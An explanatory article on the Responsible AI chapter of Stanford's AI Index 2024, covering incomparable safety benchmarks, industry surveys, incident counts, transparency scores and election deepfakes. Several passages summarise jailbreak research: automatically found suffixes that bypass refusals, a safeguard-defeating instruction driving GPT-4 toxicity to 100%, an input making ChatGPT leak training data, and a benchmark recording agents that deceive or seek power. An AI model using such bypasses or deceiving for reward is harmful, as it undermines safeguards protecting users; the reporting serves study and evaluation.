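# The Responsible AI chapter of Stanford's AI Index 2024 and its finding that developers' safety tests could not be compared

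## What is the AI Index, and what did its 2024 chapter on responsible AI cover?

The AI Index is a yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its staff gather figures on research, technical performance, the economy, education, policy and public opinion for policymakers, executives, journalists and the general public. The seventh edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, came out in April 2024. Its third chapter covered responsible AI, a term that includes privacy, transparency, safety and fairness. The chapter's first finding was that leading developers mostly tested their models against different responsible-AI benchmarks, which made the models' risks hard to compare.

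### Who produces the Index

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term Stanford project endowed by Eric and Mary Horvitz. AI100 reviews the field every few years, and its faculty director, Russ Altman, told Stanford News (2017) that it also wanted more continuous metrics. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) listed four members of the first steering committee: Yoav Shoham of Stanford, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer OpenAI.

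The AI Index's staff mostly compile, chart and summarise data from outside organisations such as GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and the research group Epoch. They also add some analysis of their own, which in 2024 included estimates of what it costs to train a large model. A chart in the Index may therefore use data collected by another organisation, and the collection methods differ from one chart to the next.

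In 2024, several members of the steering committee worked for AI companies. Its co-directors were Perrault and Clark, and Clark had co-founded the developer Anthropic. James Manyika was at Google, and Shoham had a second affiliation with the developer AI21 Labs. Stanford HAI asks readers to cite the whole committee as authors, so the report's authors include people from Anthropic and Google, two of the five developers whose testing the responsible-AI chapter assessed. The report also lists Clark among that chapter's nine contributors. The staff used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to tighten and copy-edit their drafts. A third-party wiki, Business Data Solutions' *Stanford HAI*, lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the data firm Quid among the supporting partners of the following year's edition.

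None of this shows that a company shaped a result, and the chapter criticises OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name in its first finding. The ties matter more for choices that leave little trace, such as which models and tests to include. Clark has since left the committee. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists him as emeritus and as co-chair from 2019 to 2024.

### What "responsible AI" meant in 2024

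Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, wrote the text and analysis of the chapter. Much of it concerns language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Two models' scores can be compared if both were tested on the same benchmark.

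*Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) divided its subject into four dimensions and illustrated them with an imaginary platform that analyses patients' medical data and recommends treatments.

- **Privacy and data governance.** Patients decide whether and how the platform's makers may train it on their data. The makers keep records confidential and have procedures for the quality and ethical use of the data.
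- **Transparency and explainability.** The makers disclose their data sources and design choices, and doctors and patients can get an understandable reason for each recommendation.
- **Security and safety.** The makers protect the platform against cyberattacks and misuse, and guard against its own errors.
- **Fairness.** Patients from all demographic groups receive equitable care.

The third of these, security and safety, is very broad. Reuel's definition also includes "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems", so it covers both a hacked hospital server and disputed forecasts of catastrophe. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed between editions. Reuel (2025), in the next edition's chapter, *Responsible AI*, replaced the phrase about advanced AI systems with the monitoring and management of safety-critical systems. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) has 14 dimensions in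 three layers, including new ones such as environmental sustainability and human oversight.

### The nine highlights and the evidence for each

The 2024 chapter opens with an overview, followed by a part on each of the four dimensions and a final part on AI and elections. Each dimension's part includes a count of academic papers, answers from a survey of companies, and summaries of a few studies from 2023. The nine highlights Reuel drew from this material rest on very different kinds of evidence.

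| Highlight | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers test their models against different responsible-AI benchmarks | Original analysis: the Index's reading of five developers' release papers |
| Companies worry about AI risks but have mitigated only some of them | Survey with the consultancy Accenture |
| Reported AI incidents keep rising | Outside database |
| Developers score low on transparency | Separate scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index |
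| Political deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes) are easy to make and hard to detect | Featured studies and news cases |
| Researchers have found less obvious ways to make models misbehave | Featured studies |
| Language models can output copyrighted material | Featured studies |
| ChatGPT favours the Democrats in the US and Labour in the UK | Featured research |
| Extreme AI risks are difficult to analyse | Description of a debate, without data |

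Only the first is wholly the Index's own analysis. The transparency scorecard came from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, including Nestor Maslej, the AI Index's editor in chief.

The featured studies are good evidence that a problem can occur but weaker evidence of how often it does. Reuel summarised one by Zou and colleagues, which described an automatic search for strings of characters that, when added to a request, made a model produce content it would normally refuse. That is enough to establish a weakness, and such strings often worked on other companies' models too. Omiye and colleagues asked four models nine medical questions, five times each, to see whether the answers repeated debunked ideas about race. All four gave some race-based answers, for instance about supposed differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. But the researchers had chosen questions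 already known to draw such misconceptions from doctors, and a hospital could not estimate from 45 answers per model how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. The unqualified highlight "ChatGPT is politically biased" should also be read with care, because ChatGPT's developer keeps changing it and its answers may differ a year later.

The highlight on extreme risks is a judgement about a debate among researchers. Some wanted to concentrate on present harms such as algorithmic discrimination, others on possible long-term threats to human existence. Reuel concluded, and Stanford HAI repeats on its web page, that it had become hard to tell which claims were scientifically founded and should inform policy, especially because present harms are tangible and existential threats are theoretical. She still argued that developers should monitor possible future risks while dealing with present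 ones, because nobody can guarantee that extreme risks will not materialise. She also described an early attempt at measurement, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which runs AI agents through 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and records how often they deceive, seek power or do harm in pursuit of points. Its creators found a tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, though text games are very different from the situations that worry people in this debate.

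### The survey with Accenture

Reuel drew industry's views from the Global State of Responsible AI survey, which Stanford researchers ran with Accenture in February and March 2024. A contractor collected nearly 15,900 responses, and screening reduced them to just over 1,000 organisations, each with revenue of at least $500 million. Respondents selected from a list of 14 risks those relevant to their own plans for AI. They most often selected privacy and data governance (51%), followed by security (47%), reliability (45%) and transparency (44%). Only 29% selected fairness, and in North America only 20% did.

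The survey then asked about six data-governance remedies, such as regular data audits and checks that data is used lawfully and with consent. About 90% of companies reported that they had fully put at least one in place, and the average was 2.2. Under 0.6% had all six, which would amount to three companies, since the figures cover only the roughly 510 organisations that had selected privacy as a risk. The answer scale ran from "not applied" through "ad hoc" and "rolling out" to "fully operationalized". Only the last counted, so a company halfway through introducing all six measures scored zero.

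All of these answers are self-reported. In their peer-reviewed account of the survey, *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) explained that only top executives could take part and that the recruiting firm gave them incentives. They acknowledged that respondents may have wanted to look good and that the sample may not represent its target population. They also focused on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, which probably raised the share expressing concern, so the 51% is not an estimate for large companies in general. Accenture helped pay for the work and had a commercial interest in the subject. In its own summary, Accenture (2024) estimated that full maturity in responsible AI brings a company 18% growth in AI-related revenue.

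The ranking of the risks has changed less than their percentages. When the team repeated the Accenture survey in early 2025 with 1,500 organisations, privacy still led, now at 65%, and fairness was still far behind at 35%, as Reuel reported in that year's edition. A separate survey with McKinsey, of 759 respondents, put privacy at 60% and fairness at 34%. The two surveys' figures for actual incidents differ widely. In McKinsey's, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident in the past year. In Accenture's, 56% of respondents reported an adversarial attack, meaning a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, in the past two years. The surveys covered different periods and may have counted different things as incidents, so quoting either number alone could mislead.

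The 2024 chapter also contains some small slips. Its main text gives the number of countries surveyed as 20, but its appendix gives 22. Accenture also gives 22, while Reuel and colleagues give 20 in their account of the method. For security measures, the chapter reports a worldwide average of 1.94 out of five, yet all five regional averages in the accompanying chart lie between 2.24 and 2.46. The worldwide average can't be lower than every regional average if they describe the same companies.

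### Counting incidents and papers

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial-recognition match. Reuel took from it a count of 123 incidents for 2023, which was 32.3% more than in 2022 and over twenty times the number in 2013. She warned that part of the growth may come from better reporting, with earlier incidents undercounted. (The highlight's example, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, dates from January 2024 and so falls outside the year it is meant to illustrate.)

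In the 2025 edition, Reuel gave 233 incidents for 2024, "a 56.4% increase from 2023". That percentage implies about 149 incidents for 2023, not the 123 printed in the 2024 edition. Both figures can be right because the database's editors keep adding cases from past years, according to a footnote in the 2025 chapter. Comparing the two printed totals gives a rise of 89%, which overstates the growth. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents for 2025, "up from 233 in 2024". The 2024 figure is the one printed a year earlier, so this comparison may exaggerate the increase in the same way.

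| Edition | Latest year covered | Incidents | Implied or stated count for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 123 | about 93 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 233 | about 149 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 362 | 233 |

The total also depends heavily on who counts. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, so its records are good but are added slowly, and its coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. Both series rise steeply, which supports the claim that reported incidents are increasing. Neither measures how many harms occur, in total or per use of AI, and both would rise if journalists wrote more about the subject.

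Index staff counted the papers themselves by searching the websites of six AI conferences for keywords and checking the matches by hand. For 2023 they found 393 papers on transparency and explainability, 276 on security and safety, 213 on privacy and data governance, and 212 on fairness and bias. One paper can appear under several headings. The counts rose from the year before in every area except security and safety, which fell from 285. Reuel described the 213 privacy papers as "nearly double" the 92 of 2022, although they are 2.3 times as many. The 2022 figure was down from 150, so the increase is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems.

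It is also unclear whether the staff counted submitted or accepted papers. The 2024 chapter calls them "submissions", but in the 2025 edition Reuel printed the same numbers for 2019 to 2023 as papers "accepted". Conferences reject many submissions, so a count of accepted papers would reflect reviewers' choices as well as what researchers are working on.

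## How did the chapter show that developers' safety results could not be compared?

The AI Index's staff compared what five developers had published about one flagship model each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI. They read the official papers released with these models and marked in two grids which benchmarks each paper reported results on. One grid covered nine benchmarks of general capabilities such as knowledge, mathematics and coding, and the other covered five responsible-AI benchmarks.

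Reuel writes in the chapter's appendix that the staff ignored results that developers published after release, tests by outsiders, internal evaluations, academic and professional exams, and benchmarks for anything other than text. A tick therefore means only that a developer reported a score on a public text benchmark at release. The grids do not show the score or how the developer ran the test.

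### The five benchmarks and the two grids

| Benchmark | Introduced | What it measures | Papers mentioning it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions | 369 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | How often a model continues a text with toxic language | 319 |
| ToxiGen | 2022 | How often a model writes toxic or hateful text about minority groups | 104 |
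| BOLD | 2021 | Whether the sentiment of a model's text varies with race, religion or gender | 93 |
| BBQ | 2021 | Whether a model's answers rely on social stereotypes | 75 |

Each of these leaves many choices to the tester. In RealToxicityPrompts, for example, the tester has a model continue the opening of a text and uses a separate program to rate the continuation. The developers of a language model for science, described in *Galactica* (2022), sampled 5,000 of the prompts, collected 25 short continuations of each and scored them with a classifier called the Perspective API. Another team could change any of those choices and still report a result on RealToxicityPrompts.

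The grids contain the following numbers of ticks.

| Model | General capability benchmarks (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 |
| All five | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Three developers reported results on TruthfulQA, and no more than two reported results on any other responsible AI benchmark. The ticks for GPT-4 and Llama 2 match the models' release papers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has results for six of the nine general benchmarks, and for TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) has results for all nine general benchmarks, and for TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and BOLD. The two papers therefore share six general benchmarks but only one responsible AI benchmark, TruthfulQA.

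The first grid makes general capabilities look easier to compare than they were. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same benchmark and run it in the same way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 after showing it five worked examples per question. Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives 90.04% for the largest Gemini model, but Google had the model reason through each question several times and took the consensus answer if there was one. The same model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rose to 96.0% after a little extra training on web pages related to the benchmark. Google concluded that the choice of training data can shift such results, and called for standardised benchmarks whose questions have not leaked.

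### What three developers did with TruthfulQA

The developers that reported results on TruthfulQA were OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The benchmark has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, many of them written to invite a popular but false answer. GPT-4 correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of an American rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor, it wrongly chose Presley instead of Perkins.

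OpenAI and Meta used two different forms of the test.

| | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Llama 2-Chat, 70B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of several listed answers | Write an answer |
| What counts as success | Choosing the correct answer | An answer that is both truthful and informative |
| Scorer | Answer key | A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to judge answers |
| Result | 0.59 | 64.14% |

OpenAI showed its result only as a bar in a chart, so the 0.59 comes from the AI Index's *Technical Performance* (2024), the chapter before Reuel's in the same edition. Comparing the two numbers directly would suggest that Llama 2-Chat was about five points more truthful than GPT-4. Meta's own results make that hard to believe. When Touvron and colleagues ran their version of the test on ChatGPT, it scored 78.46%, 14 points above Llama 2-Chat. On its own version, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored well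 above GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time. So GPT-4 would probably have beaten Llama 2-Chat if either company had tested both models in the same way. Anthropic's result doesn't make the comparison possible, because OpenAI and Meta used different formats and no single score could match both.

Each company's result also has its own problems. Before its final stage of training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at TruthfulQA. It improved greatly after that stage, in which people rated its answers and OpenAI adjusted the model to produce answers they preferred. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had not checked the data from this stage for TruthfulQA questions. The gain may well be real, but without that check, readers can't rule out that GPT-4 had trained on some of the test questions.

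The single tick for Llama 2 covers many different scores. Meta tested the model in four sizes, before and after training it for conversation, and the results range from 33.29% for the smallest untuned version to 67.20% for a tuned version that Meta had not released. The grid doesn't identify the natural version to quote, which is the largest tuned one, at 64.14%.

Researchers can also no longer repeat Meta's measurement exactly, because OpenAI has shut down the GPT-3 models on which the judge was based. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025), two papers on adjusting a model's internal workings, used GPT-4 to judge written answers instead. Their scores depend on GPT-4's verdicts and the instructions it received, so a difference of a few points from Meta's figures may come from the judge.

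Toxicity scores are even more sensitive to how the test is set up. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study by outside researchers, found that GPT-4's probability of producing toxic text was 0.3% when the opening text was harmless and 31% when it was already toxic. With an added instruction designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the probability was 100% in both cases. OpenAI and the outside researchers did not measure quite the same thing, but all of these numbers could appear under the heading "GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts", which is part of why such results are hard to compare.

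### Why developers reported different tests

Reuel offered three tentative explanations. Developers may drop benchmarks that are saturated, meaning that leading models all score too well for the test to distinguish them. New benchmarks may keep appearing without clear standards for reporting them. Or developers might publish only the results that make their models look good. She presented no evidence for choosing among these explanations, though the developers' papers contain some.

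Saturation could explain why some developers did not report ToxiGen results, because the test had almost nothing left to measure in conversational models. Meta's tuned models produced toxic text in at most 0.02% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 0.20%. Saturation is a poor explanation for omitting TruthfulQA, which had a best score of 0.59 and was quickly becoming more popular among researchers.

A plausible reason for the gaps in this grid is that no benchmark had become the one that customers and rivals expected to see, as MMLU had for general knowledge. The arrival of new tests is a less plausible reason, because all five benchmarks were at least about a year old when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the other four models came out later.

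Selective reporting is the most serious of the three explanations and the hardest to test, because it concerns results that nobody outside the company has seen. Meta did publish some unflattering results. Besides ChatGPT's large lead on TruthfulQA, Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest untuned Llama 2 wrote toxic text on ToxiGen more often than the largest model of the previous generation (24.60% versus 21.77%). This is evidence that Meta didn't hide every bad result, but outsiders still can't tell what Meta or any other developer left out. They would need a list of every test the developer ran before release, and the release papers don't provide one.

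A tick can even be missing because the developer was careful. GPT-4 has none for Big Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from a larger collection called BIG-bench. OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results because it had discovered that parts of BIG-bench were accidentally included in GPT-4's training data.

### How far the grids can be trusted

Five models is a small sample, and Mistral 7B is unusual among them. The AI Index describes it as a compact model, and Mistral 7B accounts for five of the 16 empty cells in the responsible-AI grid. Without it, developers reported 26 of 36 general results (72%) and nine of 20 responsible-AI results (45%). The gap between the two rates narrows from 42 percentage points to 27, so the finding does not depend on Mistral alone.

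The totals also depend on which benchmarks were chosen. Reuel described the five responsible-AI tests as popular, citing counts of papers that mentioned them, but she gave no rule for choosing only these five. Meta used all nine of the general benchmarks for Llama 2, but the list omits DROP, a reading test that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. A different list would be unlikely to reverse the result, because that would require finding safety tests that most of the five developers had reported.

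The larger risk is to read an empty cell as an absence of testing. All five developers mentioned internal safety tests, and some of these were extensive:

- OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave, and reported that it complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.
- Meta had over 350 people probe Llama 2 for weaknesses. It also collected about 2,000 hostile prompts and had three people judge each answer for safety violations.

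None of these results could earn a tick in the chapter's table. Meta's test came closest to a comparison across developers, because the company ran its prompts on ChatGPT and several openly available models as well as its own. Llama 2-Chat did as well as the others or better. But Meta had written the rules for what counted as a violation, and Touvron and colleagues warned that those rules probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. OpenAI's 82% figure compares GPT-4 only with its predecessor, so readers can't use it to compare GPT-4 with Claude 2.

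Reuel clearly distinguished testing from reporting in the body of the chapter, but she blurred the two in the highlight on its opening pages, where she wrote that leading developers "primarily test" their models against different benchmarks. The staff had counted what developers published. The highlight's title, "Robust and standardized evaluations for LLM responsibility are seriously lacking", is also a stronger claim than the grids support, as another chart in the chapter shows.

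That chart shows a public leaderboard based on DecodingTrust, which ran the same tests on every model using the access available to outsiders. The tests cover stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics and resistance to misleading input, among other things, and each model's scores are averaged into one number out of 100. In early 2024 Claude 2 led with 84.52, followed by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat with 74.72 and GPT-3.5 with 72.45. GPT-4 scored 69.24. Reuel explained that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but was more vulnerable to misleading prompts, partly because it followed instructions more faithfully. In OpenAI's own report, by contrast, GPT-4 improves on GPT-3.5 in every safety measure given.

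The leaderboard ranks models by an average, so a good result on stereotypes can hide a poor one on privacy. Reuel's description of Claude 2 as "the safest model" treats this average as conclusive. The chart also leaves out Gemini and Mistral 7B, and includes Llama 2 only in its smaller sizes. Still, it ranks three of the five developers' models on one scale. Outsiders could compare models if they had access to them and the money to run the tests, but the grids support the finding that readers could not compare them from the developers' own release papers.

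Even if every developer had reported every benchmark, most of safety would have gone unmeasured. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) extended Llama 2 to longer documents and repeated Meta's three safety benchmarks, so the two versions could be compared directly. On TruthfulQA, the new version scored 60.95% and the original scored 64.14%. The paper added that three benchmarks can hardly cover every aspect of a model's safety.

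### Truthfulness tests since TruthfulQA

In the 2024 edition, TruthfulQA seemed the natural candidate for a common standard because it had the most mentions in research papers and the most ticks in the grid. A year later, Reuel wrote that it had failed to gain widespread adoption, and the 2025 reporting table kept only BBQ from the original five benchmarks. Researchers can mention a benchmark often without developers reporting it at release, and in this case the count of papers was a poor guide to what companies would use.

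One of its successors is SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. It contains over 4,000 short factual questions with answers that are easy to mark. The best model in the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly. SimpleQA also records when a model declines to answer, and this can change which model looks better. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1%, so it was wrong on about 61%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%, so it was wrong on about 36%. Someone who needs to avoid false answers, such as a lawyer checking citations, might therefore prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

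The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard, run by the software company Vectara, instead reports how often models summarising news articles add information that the articles do not contain. This measures faithfulness to a document, so a model that accurately summarises a mistaken article passes. In the 2025 edition the lowest rate was 1.3%, and Reuel judged that the test was nearing saturation. In the 2026 edition the 15 best models ranged from 1.8% to 5.4%. Stanford HAI noted that the later figures cover a different set of models, so the higher rates do not necessarily mean that models became worse.

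Google's FACTS Grounding also supplies a document, but requires longer answers on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judge the answers. Google's models ranked first, second and third in the 2025 edition, led by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 83.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the leader on SimpleQA, came last of the nine models shown, with 61.7%. Recalling facts is evidently a different skill from sticking to a text, so a single tick for "truthfulness" would not show which one a developer had tested.

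The newest of these tests is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones, and get zero points for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. A model that got half the questions right and half wrong would score 0, while one that got 40% right, 10% wrong and declined the rest would score 30, though most older tests would rank the first model higher.

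Stanford HAI reported AA-Omniscience results for 26 models in the 2026 edition. Their hallucination rates ran from 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta to 94% for gpt-oss-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so 94% means that the model almost always guessed when it did not know, not that 94% of its answers were false. A model that knows a lot can therefore have a higher rate than one that knows less but declines to answer more often.

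KaBLE, another recent benchmark, uses 13,000 questions to test whether models can distinguish what is true from what somebody believes. In some questions the user holds a false belief, and the model has to recognise that the user believes it without accepting it as fact. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models reached 95% accuracy on false beliefs held by a third person, but only 62.6% on those held by the user.

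## What did the chapter report on privacy, transparency and election deepfakes, and has it held up?

The chapter's findings on privacy have held up well. Developers still disclose little about their models, but the yearly transparency scores rose and fell partly because the scoring changed. The chapter gave good evidence that convincing election deepfakes are cheap to make and hard to detect, but little evidence that they had changed how people voted.

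### Recovering training data from language models

A language model has memorized a passage from its training data if it can reproduce that passage. This is a privacy problem if the passage contains somebody's phone number, and may be a copyright problem if it comes from a novel.

Reuel's main example was a 2023 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They measured how much of a model's training text an outsider could recover without access to the training data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens in a row (a token is a word or part of a word). Apart from direct quotations, they had found no match longer than 25 tokens between recent news articles and older training data, so they doubled that length to rule out coincidence.

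They began with nine open models whose training data is public and had each generate a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's output was copied from its training data. Each model reproduced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages. An earlier study of GPT-2, an older model, had confirmed only 600 memorized examples because its researchers had to check each one by hand.

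Other developers keep their training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues collected nine terabytes of web text and searched it for matches to the models' output. This method misses any passage not in the collection, but they still found that 0.79% of the output of Meta's LLaMA 65B and 0.52% of Mistral 7B's was copied.

ChatGPT at first seemed much safer, at 0.02%. OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations instead of continuing a text, which made the memorized text harder to reach but did not remove it. The researchers found a kind of input that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant, and it then produced training data 150 times as often. For about $200 in fees, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, including whole poems and the personal details of dozens of people.

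Reuel's description of "new attacks" on "models like ChatGPT" is broader than the result. The attack was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo and, as far as the researchers knew, worked on no other commercial model they had tested. They told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing, so it may matter little today. But the finding that models memorize text does not depend on this attack, because older methods extracted memorized text from all the open models. Larger models also tended to output more memorized text than smaller ones.

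One remedy is a filter that checks each new token and blocks it if it would complete an exact copy of training text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built an efficient one. According to Reuel, it stopped exact copies, but models still produced the same passages with slight changes. A near-copy of an email signature can still contain the right phone number. Near-copies also wouldn't count as matches in the study by Nasr and colleagues, so their figures leave out some memorized text.

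Seven of the eight people who wrote the filter paper also worked on the extraction study, so the two studies are not independent. Other researchers can still repeat the most important measurements because the nine open models and their training data are public.

Reuel also described a method by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) that developers can use to test their own models. The developer tosses a coin for each of many test records to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains the model once. An auditor studies the model's output and guesses which records were included. The more often the guesses are right, the more the model reveals about its training data. Earlier methods needed far more computing power.

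### Copyrighted output and the US courts

One of the chapter's highlights is that language models can output copyrighted material, including excerpts from The New York Times and scenes from films. The body of the chapter covers only the films. Marcus and Southen (2024) found that the image generator Midjourney could produce nearly identical copies of film images, even when they had not asked for a particular film. A request for "animated toys" produced characters closely resembling those in *Toy Story*.

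Reuel wrote that it was becoming a central legal question whether such output violates copyright. US courts have mostly been ruling on a different question, which is whether a company may copy protected works to train a model. The Rio Times (November 2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, gave the position as follows:

- In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. One of them said that such copying will often be illegal.
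- In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.
- Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. None of the rulings above settles whether a near-copy in a chatbot's answer infringes copyright.

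Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggested in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their training data.

### How the transparency index scores developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers independently score each developer, then settle any disagreements. The developer can then contest the result.

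Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing the energy used in training counts as much as publishing a log of changes to the model. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so one that fully describes its poor labour practices can score higher than one that treats its workers well but discloses nothing.

Reuel reported the first edition, in which ten developers averaged 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, averaged 51.3 and developers of closed models averaged 30.9, but the comparison included only three open models.

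*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had already said that the researchers would adjust the indicators as the field changed. The later editions differ in other ways too.

| Edition | Developers | Indicators | Who gathered the information | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The developers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven developers themselves; the researchers for the other six | 41 |

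### How much of the rise and fall was real

Most of the rise in 2024 came from information that was new to the public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that information companies released during the scoring process added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. For example, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

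But the rise mainly reflects companies answering a questionnaire. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 in seven months for the same model. Some answers were also easy to give. The average score on data labour, meaning the people who write or label training examples, rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. Among the other 11, the average was 36%. The average score on access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

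The 17-point fall in the overall mean in 2025 is harder to interpret because many of the companies were different. Nine appear in both editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
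| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The average of these nine fell by only six points, from about 55 to 49. Most of the remaining drop came from the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14. But the nine-company average includes large gains by IBM and Writer, and the other seven companies lost 15 points on average.

Some of that loss came from stricter scoring. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

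Anthropic and Mistral also stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to search for the information. Reports compiled this way scored about half as much as those the companies wrote, partly because companies can include previously unpublished facts. To see whether the companies that did not report were also less open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as published model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that did not report seem less open, but by less than their total scores suggest.

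Some companies also clearly disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and its carbon emissions. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. So part of the fall is real, but nine unchanged indicators are too few to show exactly how much.

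The chapter's contrast between open and closed models has become less useful. In 2025 AI21 Labs and IBM, which release open models, averaged 81 for transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which also release open models, averaged 30, below the mean for all 13 companies. Anyone can download a model such as DeepSeek-R1, but they can't find out what its developer trained it on.

Reuel's broader point that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge safety still holds. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published results of risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests.

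### Deepfakes in elections

Reuel wrote in the highlights that political deepfakes "are already affecting elections across the world". Her main case was Slovakia, where an audio clip appeared on Facebook shortly before the September 2023 election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Šimečka and the journalist's newspaper disputed the clip, and fact-checkers thought AI manipulation was likely. The clip came out during a legally required quiet period, which made it hard to rebut, and Meta's rules on manipulated media did not cover audio.

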